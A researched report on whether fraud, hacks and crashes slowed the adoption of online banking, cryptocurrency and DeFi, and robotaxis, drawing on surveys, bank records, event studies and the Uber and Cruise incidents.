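The research firm eMarketer found that US online banking had grown by only 3% at the end of 2005, and it expected growth of about 4% up to 2010. Sutherland (2006) reported the forecast in *Consumers Losing Trust in Online Banking* but did not make clear whether the 4% was yearly. Either way, eMarketer expected online banking to spread very slowly when only 38% of US households used it.

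The same article gave some reason to doubt this. In a survey by another firm, JupiterResearch, 45% of consumers were worried about data breaches, but security ranked only fourth among their concerns. Convenience, such as having a cash machine nearby, ranked first. JupiterResearch's analyst did not expect severe harm to the industry, though he thought 2006 could be a critical year.

In January 2007 CU Times, a trade publication for credit unions, reported an estimate by the research firm Gartner that more than 8.5 million US adults had stopped banking online because of security concerns. Gartner also estimated that 68.3 million adults could bank online but didn't, and that 23.7 million of them, about a third, did not consider it safe. Its analyst Avivah Litan blamed the many breaches that companies had disclosed in 2005 and 2006.

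The 8.5 million people Gartner counted as leaving were about 5% of the adults then online. The figure doesn't subtract people who joined in the same period or later came back, so it doesn't show whether total use was falling.

### What happened instead

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, measures the share of people aged 16 to 74 who banked online in the three months before its yearly survey, according to DBnomics' *Individuals using the internet for internet banking*. The table's 2007 and 2017 figures come from The Irish Times' *Use of online banking more than doubled in Ireland in last 10 years*, the 2010 and 2016 figures from Destatis' *Online banking slightly more popular in Germany than across the EU* (2017), and the latest figures from Trading Economics' *Individuals using the internet for internet banking*.

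| Year | EU residents aged 16 to 74 who banked online |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 25% |
| 2010 | 36% |
| 2016 | 49% |
| 2017 | 51% |
| 2025 | 70% |

The last figure leaves out the United Kingdom, which has since left the EU. This probably makes little difference, because Trading Economics gives 34% for 2010 and Destatis gives 36%. Use grew by an average of at least two percentage points a year in every interval in the table, and fastest between 2007 and 2010, when eMarketer had expected slow growth in the United States. Among people who use the internet, the share who bank online rose from 56% in 2015 to 74% in 2025, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026).

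The FDIC, the agency that insures US bank deposits, surveyed almost 30,000 households in June 2023. American Banker's *FDIC says banking access grows, yet racial disparities remain* reports that 48.3% of households with a bank account mainly used mobile banking to reach it, up from 5.5% in 2013 (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). The share who mainly used a website, which the FDIC counts separately, fell by more than a third over the same decade. The use of bank tellers fell by more than half, so households were not giving up on internet banking.

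These US figures rule out lasting stagnation. Among households with accounts, the share whose main method was mobile banking in 2023 was larger than the share of all households that had banked online in 2006. The figures can't be used to test eMarketer's forecast for 2010 directly, because they start later and record only each household's main method.

National figures need more caution. Germany's online banking figure fell from 65% in 2020 to 50% in 2021 and was 67% in 2024, while Austria's and Czechia's rose throughout. A change in how Germany ran the survey is a more likely explanation than about a quarter of its online banking customers leaving in a single year and then returning.

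### Who stayed away?

Riek and colleagues used a 2012 Eurobarometer survey to find people who avoided online banking out of fear. Eurobarometers are the European Commission's regular opinion surveys, and for this one interviewers questioned people face to face in all 27 countries then in the EU. Riek and colleagues later repeated the analysis with surveys from 2013 and 2014. Each analysis covered roughly 18,000 to 20,000 internet users.

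In the researchers' model, experiencing cybercrime makes people see more risk, which makes them avoid online services. The researchers measured experience by survey answers about five kinds of cybercrime, including identity theft and fraudulent emails, and perceived risk by how much people worried about six kinds. They measured avoidance by whether people said concern about cybercrime had made them less likely to bank online. They used structural equation modeling, which combines each set of related answers into a score and estimates the links between the scores at the same time.

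Both links appeared in all three years, but they were weak. People whose experience score was one standard deviation higher had a perceived risk score 0.22 to 0.28 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation is the typical distance from the average). A one-standard-deviation increase in perceived risk raised the tendency to avoid online banking by 0.09 standard deviations in 2012, 0.17 in 2013 and 0.14 in 2014.

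By a rough calculation from the 2014 figure, about 12% of people with average concern would avoid online banking, compared with about 15% of those one standard deviation more concerned. Experience has a smaller effect because it acts by raising concern, which in turn raises avoidance. One standard deviation more experience would increase the share who avoid online banking by less than one percentage point.

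Even these small effects may be overestimated. Riek and colleagues think the link between experience and worry may be inflated because the questions about them came one after the other and named nearly the same crimes. People also reported their own behavior, and someone who says they are "less likely" to bank online may still do it.

Most victims protected themselves rather than stop using online services. In the main models, people with more experience of cybercrime were more likely to have changed their security settings (coefficients of 0.32 to 0.39) and to use different passwords for different sites (0.16 to 0.23). Worry alone had no reliable effect on either. *How Do Consumers React to Cybercrime?* (Böhme and Moore, 2012) found in the 2012 survey that concern about cybercrime kept people from using online services more than experience of it did. The paper suggests that the experience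 may be less painful than people fear.

Among internet users who felt very confident about buying or banking online, 9% said cybercrime made them less likely to bank online, compared with 24% of those who felt not at all confident. But the very confident users reported almost twice as much identity theft (9.2% versus 4.8%), probably because they spent more time online.

Riek and colleagues suspected that the less confident users were reacting to news reports, but the survey's measure of news exposure was too poor to use in their model. Böhme and Moore used simpler regressions and found that people who had heard nothing about cybercrime were more likely to bank online. They found no such difference for online shopping. This is the most direct evidence in these surveys that publicity about failures deters people from online banking, but it is only a correlation, and people who follow news about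 cybercrime may differ from others in ways the regressions did not account for.

### How can fear and use rise together?

Between 2012 and 2014, the share of people who said they avoided online banking fell, even though concern about cybercrime rose. The figures below are shares of EU internet users.

| | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about identity theft | 61.3% | 51.7% | 68.0% |
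| Had experienced identity theft | 8.2% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Less likely to bank online because of cybercrime | 14.6% | 14.8% | 12.2% |
| Banked online | 48.4% | 48.4% | 54.0% |

The 2013 figures are just as odd, because concern dropped by almost ten percentage points but no more people banked online than before. Some of the changes in concern may come from how the surveys measured it, since worry about all six kinds of crime fell in 2013 and rose sharply in 2014.

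The model compares people within the same year, whereas the table compares one year with the next. Both can be right if something else reduces avoidance among worried and unworried people alike. For example, if 60% of people are worried in the first year, and 16% of the worried and 12.5% of the others avoid online banking, total avoidance is 14.6%. If 68% are worried two years later, but avoidance has fallen to 13.2% among them and 10% among the others, the total is 12.2%. Worried people are more likely to avoid online banking in both years, even though worry has spread and total avoidance has declined.

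The surveys do not show what else was involved, because they had no questions about how useful or easy people found online banking. Riek and colleagues also suggest that people avoided risk without using online banking less. The share who visited only websites they knew and trusted rose from 33.9% to 35.7%. A worried person can do this and still bank online, preferably with a large, familiar bank.

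### Customers who lost money and banks that lost customers

Bank records show what people actually did after a fraud. In *Security, Fraudulent transactions and Customer Loyalty*, Somanchi and Telang followed more than 500,000 customers of one of the largest US banks between 2008 and 2013. About 20,000 of them reported charges that the bank agreed were unauthorized and refunded within ten days. The researchers matched each victim with three similar customers who had reported no fraud, and checked who closed all their accounts within six months.

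| Outcome of the complaint | Left within six months | Estimated effect of the event |
|---|---|---|
| Bank refunded an unauthorized charge | 6.7% | +3.2 percentage points |
| Merchant refunded the charge | 5.7% | +2.3 percentage points |
| Bank refused the claim | 13.1% | +7.3 percentage points |
| Customer withdrew the claim | 5.5% | no significant effect |
| No complaint (matched customers) | 3.8% | |

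The 3.2 is a difference in percentage points. Victims were about three-quarters more likely to leave than the matched customers (6.7% versus 3.8%), although more than nine in ten stayed. Fraud victims may also have been more likely to change banks anyway. To allow for this, Somanchi and Telang compared them with victims who stayed longer and might leave later. The estimated effect then fell to about 1 percentage point for refunded victims and 2.7 for those whose claims the bank refused. A refunded fraud probably raises the chance of leaving by between 1 and 3 points.

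Customers who left a bank may have continued to bank online elsewhere, but the records do not include where they went. Many of the frauds also involved stolen card details and had nothing to do with online banking.

In *Cyberattacks on Small Banks and the Impact on Local Banking Markets*, Gogolin, Lim and Vallascas measured how deposits changed after 16 hacks of US banks between 2005 and 2017. The banks had assets of up to $10 billion, and every hack exposed customers' personal or financial information. Using difference-in-differences, they compared the hacked banks' branches with branches of similar-sized banks in the same counties, from three years before each hack to three years after. Deposit growth at the hacked banks' branches was about 22 percentage points lower. Deposits there still grew, but the banks lost about a seventh of their local market share.

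Large banks' branches in the affected counties grew about 15 percentage points faster than the same banks' branches in neighboring counties. The gains were larger for banks with an excellent reputation among customers, while other small banks gained nothing. These results fit the pattern of rivals benefiting from a failure, and give no sign that savers were abandoning banks. They don't show whether savers kept banking online, since people can move deposits between banks without logging in.

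The loss is much larger and lasts longer than most reactions to breaches at shops and websites, and than the weak response at the Indian bank discussed earlier. One likely reason is that savers decide once to move their money and then need a new reason to bring it back, whereas customers who switched to cash after the Zomato breach had to choose again with every order. But the average covers only 16 hacks, so one or two unusual cases could change it considerably.

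Gogolin and colleagues found no reaction to 21 other breaches at small banks, such as lost laptops, card fraud and leaks by employees. The losses after hacks were concentrated in counties with fewer broadband connections and lower incomes, where the researchers assume people know less about digital technology. As in the Eurobarometer surveys, the people least comfortable online seem to have reacted most.

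### Refunds, liability and stronger logins

Refunds are one plausible reason why fraud did not keep more people away from online banking. Somanchi and Telang note that US banks cover customers' losses in most cases, partly because regulation requires it. Customers' liability for unauthorized online transfers is limited, much as it is for debit card fraud. Customers who expect a refund have less reason to fear losing their savings, though fraud would still cause them some brief inconvenience and worry.

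The table above supports this, because customers whose claims the bank refused left about twice as often as those it refunded. But the bank refused claims when it concluded that the charge was genuine, so these customers had also been told, in effect, that they were wrong. Some may have left because of the accusation more than the money. Refunded customers also left more often than people with no fraud at all, so a refund does not fully restore trust. Somanchi and Telang think uncertainty is part of the reason, since victims rarely learn who took the money or whether it could happen again.

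Stronger authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, may also have helped. In October 2005 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, a body of US bank regulators, issued guidelines urging banks to replace simple passwords by the end of 2006. The fraud of those years may have prompted the guidelines.

There is little evidence that more secure logins attracted customers. Sutherland reported that three-quarters of European consumers banked online, and that analysts attributed this to Europe's earlier use of disposable passwords and two-step logins. But Eurostat found that only 25% of people aged 16 to 74 did so in 2007. The higher figure may describe a narrower group, such as internet users in a few countries, and it can't show that better security had put Europe as a whole ahead.

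Inconvenient security measures can also drive people away. In Gartner's survey, only about 32% of consumers were somewhat or very willing to use a separate security device, and nearly 30% of those aged 65 and over were not willing at all. Identity theft victims were the most willing. Stricter logins may therefore have reassured fraud victims but put off older customers, who are still the least likely to bank online. In 2025, 61% of EU internet users aged 65 to 74 banked online, compared with 78% of those aged 25 to 64.

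### How long a delay did fear cause?

EU Reporter's *Cybercrime threats* noted that 70% of EU internet users felt able to shop or bank online, but only about 50% did. Cybercrime can't explain the whole gap, because only 14.8% in the same survey said it made them less likely to bank online, and people may not want a service they are able to use. The article nevertheless attributed the gap to cybercrime, and many officials and journalists in 2013 thought the harm was large.

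The 2014 survey can be used to estimate the longest delay that cybercrime could have caused. If none of the 12.2% who said they were less likely to bank online did so, and all of them would have without cybercrime, then use would have been 66% instead of 54%. That difference equals five to seven years of growth at the rates seen in the years before and after the survey. The true delay must be shorter, because some of these people did bank online, only less often, and others would have stayed away for other reasons.

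The coefficients in Riek and colleagues' model imply a much smaller effect. If everyone's perceived risk had been one standard deviation lower, the share avoiding online banking would have fallen from about 12% to a little under 10%. Even if everyone who no longer avoided online banking had used it, use would have been only slightly more than a year ahead of where it was. This estimate assumes that perceived risk causes people to avoid online banking, and it leaves out people who stayed off the internet altogether, some of whom may have done so out of fear.

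Differences between countries suggest that other causes mattered far more. In 2024, 98% of people in Denmark banked online, compared with 31% in Bulgaria, a gap several times larger than any the surveys link to fear of cybercrime. Online banking could also grow while the fear persisted. Bank card and online banking fraud was still among the most frequent worries of Europeans surveyed about cybercrime in October 2019, according to eucrim's *Eurobarometer*.

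## Did thefts and hacks slow the spread of cryptocurrency?

People who lose cryptocurrency to a thief usually have no bank that must refund them and no way to reverse the transfer. If fear of theft slows the adoption of financial technologies, it should slow cryptocurrency more than it slowed online banking. Most people buy coins at an exchange, a company that trades coins and often holds them for its customers. Others use decentralized finance, or DeFi, in which programs do the lending and trading instead of banks and brokers. These programs run on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain. The usual measure of DeFi's size is total value locked, the dollar value of the coins that users have deposited in these programs.

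### Five large thefts

| Target | Date | Amount taken | What happened to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange | Early 2014 | $460 million | Went bankrupt |
| The DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain | June 2016 | About $50 million | Closed after Ethereum's developers reversed the theft |
| Coincheck, a Japanese exchange | January 2018 | $534 million | Repaid customers and continued under a new owner |
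| Ronin, a link between Ethereum and an online game | March 2022 | $624 million | Reopened after about three months |
| Bybit, an exchange | February 2025 | $1.44 billion | Stayed open and covered the loss |

The amounts for Mt. Gox and Coincheck come from *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025), and those for Ronin and Bybit come from *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026). The second paper counts 218 incidents over four years, with losses totaling about $7.76 billion.

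These thefts mostly exposed weaknesses in how companies guarded coins, except at The DAO, whose program had a flaw. At Coincheck, attackers tricked employees, planted malware and emptied wallets that were connected to the internet. At Ronin, attackers obtained the secret keys that authorize withdrawals, and *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) stresses that the underlying cryptography did not fail. Customers could therefore reasonably blame the company and move their coins elsewhere.

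Most victims of the later thefts also got their money back, which may have limited the damage to adoption, much as refunds did in online banking. Mt. Gox's customers, by contrast, waited about ten years for partial repayment.

### Did people stop using cryptocurrency?

Cryptocurrency use grew over the whole period. Morin, Moore and Olson's *Breaking the Stablecoin Buck* notes that thousands of exchanges have opened since Mt. Gox collapsed, and that trading has grown despite repeated warnings that thefts could trigger an "extinction event." Ethereum was less than a year old when the thief attacked The DAO, so there is no full year before the attack to compare with. It later became the main blockchain for DeFi, which grew from less than $1 billion in 2020 to around $180 billion in 2021, according to PYMNTS's *DeFi Investors Pull $14 Billion Following Cyberattacks*.

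Adoption looks weaker in the years around the Ronin theft. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of US adults who had ever invested in, traded or used cryptocurrency was 16% in 2021 and 2022, and 17% in 2023 and 2024. Because the surveys counted anyone who had ever used it, they don't measure how many people quit, but the flat figures do mean that few newcomers were joining. Fear may have been one reason, since 63% of US adults in 2024 had little or no confidence that cryptocurrency was safe and reliable.

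The standstill should not be blamed on the Ronin theft, however, because the cryptocurrency LUNA collapsed two months later from a flaw in its design. *I Experienced More than 10 DeFi Scams* (2024) puts the losses from that collapse at $60 billion, nearly a hundred times what the thieves took from Ronin. The same paper describes DeFi as still heavily used in 2024, with $130 billion locked, even though incidents had cost more than $1.95 billion the year before.

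In November 2022 the exchange FTX also collapsed, but this was a fraud by its managers, who had secretly passed about $8 billion of customers' money to a trading firm that FTX's founder also owned. A jury convicted the founder a year later. FTX's collapse may have frightened more people than any theft, but it made them distrust the people running exchanges, a problem better security would not fix. The distinction between fraud and a security failure is less clear for Mt. Gox, whose collapse Morin and colleagues attribute to unauthorized trading by insiders.

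The best available measure of cryptocurrency use around the time of the Bybit theft is the total value of Tether in circulation. Tether is a stablecoin, a token that aims to keep a fixed price, in this case one dollar, and traders use it as cash inside cryptocurrency markets. Morin and colleagues report that the value in circulation rose 37%, from $112 billion in July 2024 to $154 billion in June 2025. The Bybit theft, the largest on record, happened in the middle of that period. Because Tether's price barely moves, the increase reflects more tokens rather than a higher price. However, it doesn't show how many people held them, and growth might have been faster without the theft.

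### Why price cycles confuse the comparison

Cryptocurrency prices rise and fall in large cycles, and people join when prices rise, so comparing use a year before a theft with use a year after can mislead. The thefts at Mt. Gox, Coincheck, Ronin and Bybit all came within five months after Bitcoin reached a record price. That is partly because the same number of coins is worth more dollars near a peak, so thefts at those times are more likely to rank among the largest. Prices often fall after a peak anyway, and a simple comparison would attribute the slump to the theft.

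Research by Gandal and others, cited by Morin and colleagues, found that a single actor had manipulated trading at the Mt. Gox exchange and pushed Bitcoin's price from $150 to $1,000 within a few months. Some of the later fall in price may therefore have happened because the manipulation ended, and would have come even if customers' coins had been safe.

Total value locked has the same problem. If users have deposited 10 million ether (Ethereum's currency) and its price falls from $2,500 to $2,000, the total drops from $25 billion to $20 billion even though nobody has withdrawn anything. EconoTimes' *Aave’s Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL* (2026) warns about this. The drop in DeFi's total from $180 billion in 2021 to $130 billion in 2024 therefore doesn't show that users left.

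A rising market can also hide the harm done by a theft. Attackers exploited the DeFi exchange Sushi in November 2020 and again in January 2021. Between the two attacks, the total value of its tokens rose from $210 million to $1.3 billion as prices surged across the market. Both thefts were small, but even one that cut Sushi's value by a tenth would not have been visible in a chart of that period.

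### What happened to prices in the days after a hack?

Event studies reduce this problem by covering only a few days or weeks around each hack. In *The Economic Impact of DeFi Crime Events on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs)*, Kitzler, Paquet-Clouston and Haslhofer examined 22 attacks on DeFi projects between 2020 and 2022. These projects issue tokens that carry voting rights, somewhat like shares. They compared each project's token, from one day before the attack was announced to two days after, with other tokens whose prices had moved similarly over the previous three months.

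Twelve of the 22 tokens had statistically significant falls, averaging 13.5%. These ranged from 1.5% to 59.3%, and a few large falls raised the average; half of the twelve tokens lost about 7% or less. Across all 22 attacks, the average fall was about 5%. Four tokens rose significantly, one by 36%. The test was lenient, because a fall in any six-hour interval could count and the researchers accepted a 10% risk of a false positive each time.

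Trading volume rose significantly after 15 of the attacks. Volume includes panic selling, so the rise does not mean that more people were using the service. In the Complexity Science Hub's *Crypto Hacks*, Kitzler said that some investors sold quickly to limit their losses while others bought in the hope of a profit.

Azar, Olivas and Sinha (2025), in *The Price of Processing*, found a larger effect in 49 DeFi hacks between 2020 and 2024. The affected project's token fell by an average of about 27% within 24 hours, but this average gives more weight to thefts that were large compared with the project's value. The median token lost only about 10% over the two days around the hack. More than a third of the 27% fall came before any public announcement, apparently because skilled traders had spotted the theft on the blockchain.

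A hack seems to harm other projects much less than the one attacked. Li (2025), in *The Blockchain Challenge*, studied six major DeFi thefts and found that the hacked projects' own tokens became much harder to trade without moving the price, while the effects on mainstream DeFi tokens were limited. Together, these studies are good evidence that a hack harms the project, at least for a few days, but they measure investors' expectations, not whether users withdrew.

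Morin and colleagues looked for a wider reaction to 44 thefts from exchanges between 2017 and 2025. They reasoned that frightened customers at any exchange might sell Tether for slightly less than a dollar to get out quickly. Tether had a cumulative loss of about 0.5% over the 21 days after a theft, before its price returned to a dollar. Thefts between 2017 and early 2019 moved the price by up to half a cent, but by early 2021 the effect had fallen to about zero. The researchers found no effect on Bitcoin's price.

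The effect may have shrunk because traders learned less from each new failure of a familiar kind. It may also have shrunk because traders came to trust Tether more, without becoming any calmer about thefts. In early 2021 Tether published its first reports on its reserves and settled with New York's attorney general, who had investigated them.

One of the paper's comparisons also fits poorly with its conclusion. At Binance, a large exchange, the prices of other coins in Tether rose by more than 3% on average in the ten days after a theft. Morin and colleagues interpret this as a fall in Tether's value, but a discount of half a percent can explain only a small part of the rise. Some of the other coins may themselves have risen in value.

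Earlier and rival studies disagree about Bitcoin:

- Lee and Milunovich (2025), in *Beyond the breach*, found that Bitcoin fell by 1.368% on the days of cyberattacks on exchanges. The results were similar for 2012 to 2018 and for 2019 to 2023, so they saw no sign that the market was getting used to attacks.
- An earlier paper by the same two researchers put the fall at 1.51% but found that it weakened after 2019.
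- Brown and Douglass found that prices often rose shortly after major thefts between 2014 and 2019, and suggested that the news coverage had drawn attention to cryptocurrency.
- *The effects of hacking events on bitcoin* found that hacks gave investors a chance to profit, but not for long.
- The University of Vaasa describes research by Klaus Grobys in which hacks made Bitcoin's price more volatile. Ether's price showed no immediate response, but its volatility rose later by about as much as Bitcoin's.

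Differences in method may explain some of this disagreement. Bitcoin's price often moves by several percent in a day, so a one-day fall of 1.4% would be hard to detect in the six-week window that Morin and colleagues used. The studies also examined different attacks. None of them found a large or lasting fall in Bitcoin's price. The rise that Brown and Douglass found is consistent with publicity attracting users, but the price can also rise because existing traders buy more.

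Trading volume at the attacked exchange is a slightly better measure of actual use. Morin and colleagues cite a study in which attacks and other security shocks at Mt. Gox led to fewer large trades. But at Bitfinex, another exchange, only 4 of 17 attacks that flooded its website with traffic significantly lowered Bitcoin trading. Breaches are also strongly correlated with exchanges closing later, although badly run exchanges may be more likely both to suffer breaches and to fail.

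### The DeFi withdrawals of April 2026

In the spring of 2026, hackers took $280 million from Drift, a DeFi exchange, and then about $290 million from KelpDAO, which issues a token called rsETH that represents deposited ether. PYMNTS links the KelpDAO thieves to the North Korean government. The KelpDAO theft is the clearest case so far of a theft emptying a service that the thieves had not broken into.

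The KelpDAO theft took place at a bridge, a service that releases tokens on one blockchain after receiving evidence of a transaction on another. *Lessons Not Learned* (2026) explains that the bridge's code had passed repeated audits, but KelpDAO's setup accepted messages that only one verifier had approved. The attacker fed that verifier false data. The risky setting was publicly visible before the theft.

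The thieves then used stolen tokens as collateral to borrow $230 million from Aave, DeFi's biggest lender. If the tokens proved worthless, Aave would be unable to recover the loans. Aave also pays withdrawals only from money it hasn't lent out, so depositors had good reason to withdraw before that money could run out.

News of the theft came on Saturday, April 18. By Monday, Aave had lost about $9 billion in net withdrawals, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Top DeFi Lender* (2026). Some of Aave's pools ran out of money to pay withdrawals. *Aave Hit by $15B Outflows* (Oramas, 2026) reports that deposits fell by $15.1 billion in three and a half days, while total value locked fell by $7.8 billion. The drop in total value locked is probably smaller because that measure leaves out money Aave has lent. When a borrower repays a loan and the lender withdraws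 the money, deposits fall but total value locked does not.

| Date in 2026 | Aave's total value locked |
|---|---|
| Just before the theft | $26.4 billion |
| April 23 | $18.6 billion |
| May 16 | About $14.8 billion |
| Early June | About $14.5 billion |
| November 10 | $16.4 billion |

The May figure is calculated from Whale Alert's *Aave Restores WETH LTV Ratios Across Six Networks as rsETH Recovery Progresses*, which gives a fall of about 44%, or $11.6 billion, in a month. The June figure is from AMBCrypto's *Aave restores lending activity as rsETH recovery refills 117K tokens*, and the November figure is from EconoTimes.

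Over the same month, total value locked fell by 13% at Lido, a service that pools ether to earn rewards and that the thieves had not used in the same way. The theft therefore reduced Aave's total value locked by about 31 percentage points, on a rough difference-in-differences estimate. This estimate may be too low because the panic may have caused some of Lido's fall, and because Aave also held stablecoins, which do not lose value when ether does.

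KelpDAO and Aave recovered quickly. Bankless' *Where Aave’s Crisis Recovery Stands* reports that a donation campaign secured more than $300 million to cover the shortfall. By June, KelpDAO had restored the missing backing for its tokens and Aave's markets were operating normally, according to Digital Money Box's *Kelp DAO Restores 116K rsETH as Aave Confirms Full Recovery*.

The deposits did not return as quickly. By November, Aave had regained only about a sixth of what it had lost by June, and its total was still 38% below its level before the theft. At its growth rate between June and November, it would not reach its old level until about the middle of 2028. EconoTimes' *Aave V4 Deposits Pass $2 Billion* (2026) reports that deposits in the latest version of Aave's software passed $2 billion in November, though some of this money may have come from older versions.

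A lower ether price cannot explain most of the gap. The thieves took 116,500 rsETH worth about $292 million, or roughly $2,500 each. Each token represents at least one ether, so ether cost at most about $2,500 in April. The site that published *How the rsETH Bridge Exploit Tested Aave's Solvency* (Thompson, 2026) listed ether at $2,266 in late 2026, so its price had fallen by at most about a tenth. Other coins on Aave may have lost more value, and some users may have left for reasons unrelated to the theft.

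### Project, sector and cryptocurrency as a whole

PYMNTS reports that investors had withdrawn close to $14 billion from DeFi as a whole by early May, leaving about $86 billion. Most of this roughly 14% fall happened at Aave. Whale Alert found that 31 of the 50 largest DeFi projects lost value over the month to mid-May, which suggests a broader decline, though falling coin prices would have the same effect.

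An effect on cryptocurrency as a whole is even harder to see. Someone who takes ether out of Aave still owns it and may keep it in a private wallet or at an exchange. The withdrawals are therefore evidence that people used DeFi less, but not that they gave up cryptocurrency.

The size of the reaction may still be consistent with the finding that markets had grown used to thefts. The attack was partly new, since earlier thieves had mostly exploited stolen keys or faulty programs, and a new kind of danger should frighten people more. A simpler explanation is that Aave's depositors thought their own money was at risk, while customers of other exchanges had no such direct reason to leave when thieves robbed Bybit.

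The theft may have had its largest effect on institutions that had not yet adopted DeFi. Ryan Rugg, who heads digital assets for Citi's treasury and trade business, said in a PYMNTS podcast that the theft might delay their adoption, though she did not consider it a defining setback. The institutions' decisions would depend on whether companies could add enough security and backup at every layer. The theft also had a modest effect within the industry, where Thompson reports that it prompted tougher controls on the risks of bridges.

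### How regulators changed the pace

A government order can reduce use much more sharply than a theft does. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes users' coins to hide where they came from. One reason was that North Korean hackers had used it to launder money from the Ronin theft. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025) counted the service's first-time users on three blockchains. Before the sanctions, the service often gained more than 600 new depositors a week on Ethereum. Within four weeks of the order, the number of new users had fallen by more than 90% on all three blockchains. It had not recovered by June 2025, three months after the government partly lifted the sanctions.

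Tornado Cash's program kept running, so the collapse came mainly from legal risk. The Ronin theft thus helped severely curb one service, through a gatekeeper's action rather than users' fear of theft. However, Tornado Cash was an unusual target because its whole purpose was to hide the source of money.

The Mt. Gox and Coincheck thefts both took place in Japan, and regulators there responded differently each time. After Mt. Gox, parliament passed a law that took effect in April 2017 and required exchanges to register with the Financial Services Agency, keep customers' money separate from their own and submit to inspections. The law also gave cryptocurrency a clear legal status, which made it easier for ordinary companies to offer it. Japan became one of the world's largest Bitcoin markets that year. The law may have contributed to that growth, but cryptocurrency prices were also rising sharply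 worldwide.

The response to the Coincheck hack held back exchanges. The agency investigated Coincheck, inspected other exchanges and ordered several to suspend business or improve their security. It registered no new exchange for about a year, until it approved Coincheck in January 2019. Later rules required exchanges to keep nearly all customers' coins offline and limited how much customers could borrow to trade.

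It is uncertain how much this slowed adoption, because Bitcoin lost about three-quarters of its value during 2018 and interest also fell in countries without such rules. Companies waiting to open exchanges couldn't do so for a year, but customers could still use the registered ones. Japanese exchanges had about 3.5 million customers in early 2018 and more than 12 million accounts in early 2025. The figures aren't fully comparable, since one person can have several accounts, but they make a lasting halt in adoption very unlikely.

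The rules also helped customers when FTX collapsed. Its Japanese branch had kept customers' assets separate from its own, as the law required, and began returning them in February 2023, while most FTX customers elsewhere had to wait for the bankruptcy court.

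## Did crashes slow the deployment of self-driving cars?

Robotaxis are self-driving cars that carry paying passengers without a driver. A robotaxi company can lose its whole service in a day, even if demand hasn't fallen, because many places require permits. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides where and how the cars may drive, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, investigates defects and oversees recalls. Arizona had much looser rules in 2018, but its governor could still order a company off the roads.

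Uber and Cruise each had one notorious crash and later gave up developing robotaxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, became the largest robotaxi operator in the United States despite a series of recalls and investigations.

### Uber and the death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. The safety driver, who was there to take over if the system failed, was streaming a television show on her phone.

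The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot regulate companies, published its findings in November 2019. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

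The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second because Uber had built in a delay to prevent sudden stops for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had installed.

The Board named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and driver supervision, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It found that Arizona's weak oversight of testing contributed as well.

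Uber stopped testing in every city immediately after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state eight days later, which only prolonged the existing halt. Uber closed its Arizona operation in May and returned to public roads in December 2018, after a nine-month halt, with a few cars in Pittsburgh.

In December 2020, Uber sold its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora. The crash does not fully explain the sale. In April 2019, a year after Herzberg's death, Toyota, its supplier Denso and the investment company SoftBank agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. By late 2020, the pandemic had sharply reduced Uber's ride business, and the company was shedding projects that lost money. Uber's competitor Lyft also sold its self-driving unit a few months later, though it had had no comparable crash.

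Uber's cars had also been performing badly before the crash. The New York Times reported in March 2018 that they were struggling to drive 13 miles in Arizona between interventions by the safety driver, while Waymo's cars averaged about 5,600 miles in California. Companies count interventions differently, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than 400 to 1. The crash probably hastened the end of a program that was already far behind.

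Uber still sells robotaxi rides in other companies' cars. AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis* lists a report from December 2, 2026 that Uber and its partner Motional had removed the safety drivers from their robotaxis in Las Vegas.

### Cruise and its account of the San Francisco crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was expanding quickly in the summer of 2023. On August 10 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire truck, and the DMV had Cruise halve its fleet while the agency investigated.

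On October 2 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on October 24. It declared the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video.

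Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had tried to show regulators the full video, but a poor internet connection had interrupted it in some meetings. None of the employees had mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm did not find that they had meant to deceive, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and paid a $500,000 fine.

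The effect of the crash is therefore hard to separate from the effect of how Cruise reported it. In August the DMV had responded to a collision with a fire truck by limiting the fleet, which suggests that it was willing to use milder measures than a suspension. But dragging a person under a car is much worse than hitting a fire truck, so the DMV might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had described everything immediately.

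Two days after the suspension, Cruise halted its driverless cars in every other state. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company dismissed about a quarter of its employees in December. In 2024, Cruise put cars back on the road in a few cities, with safety drivers. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

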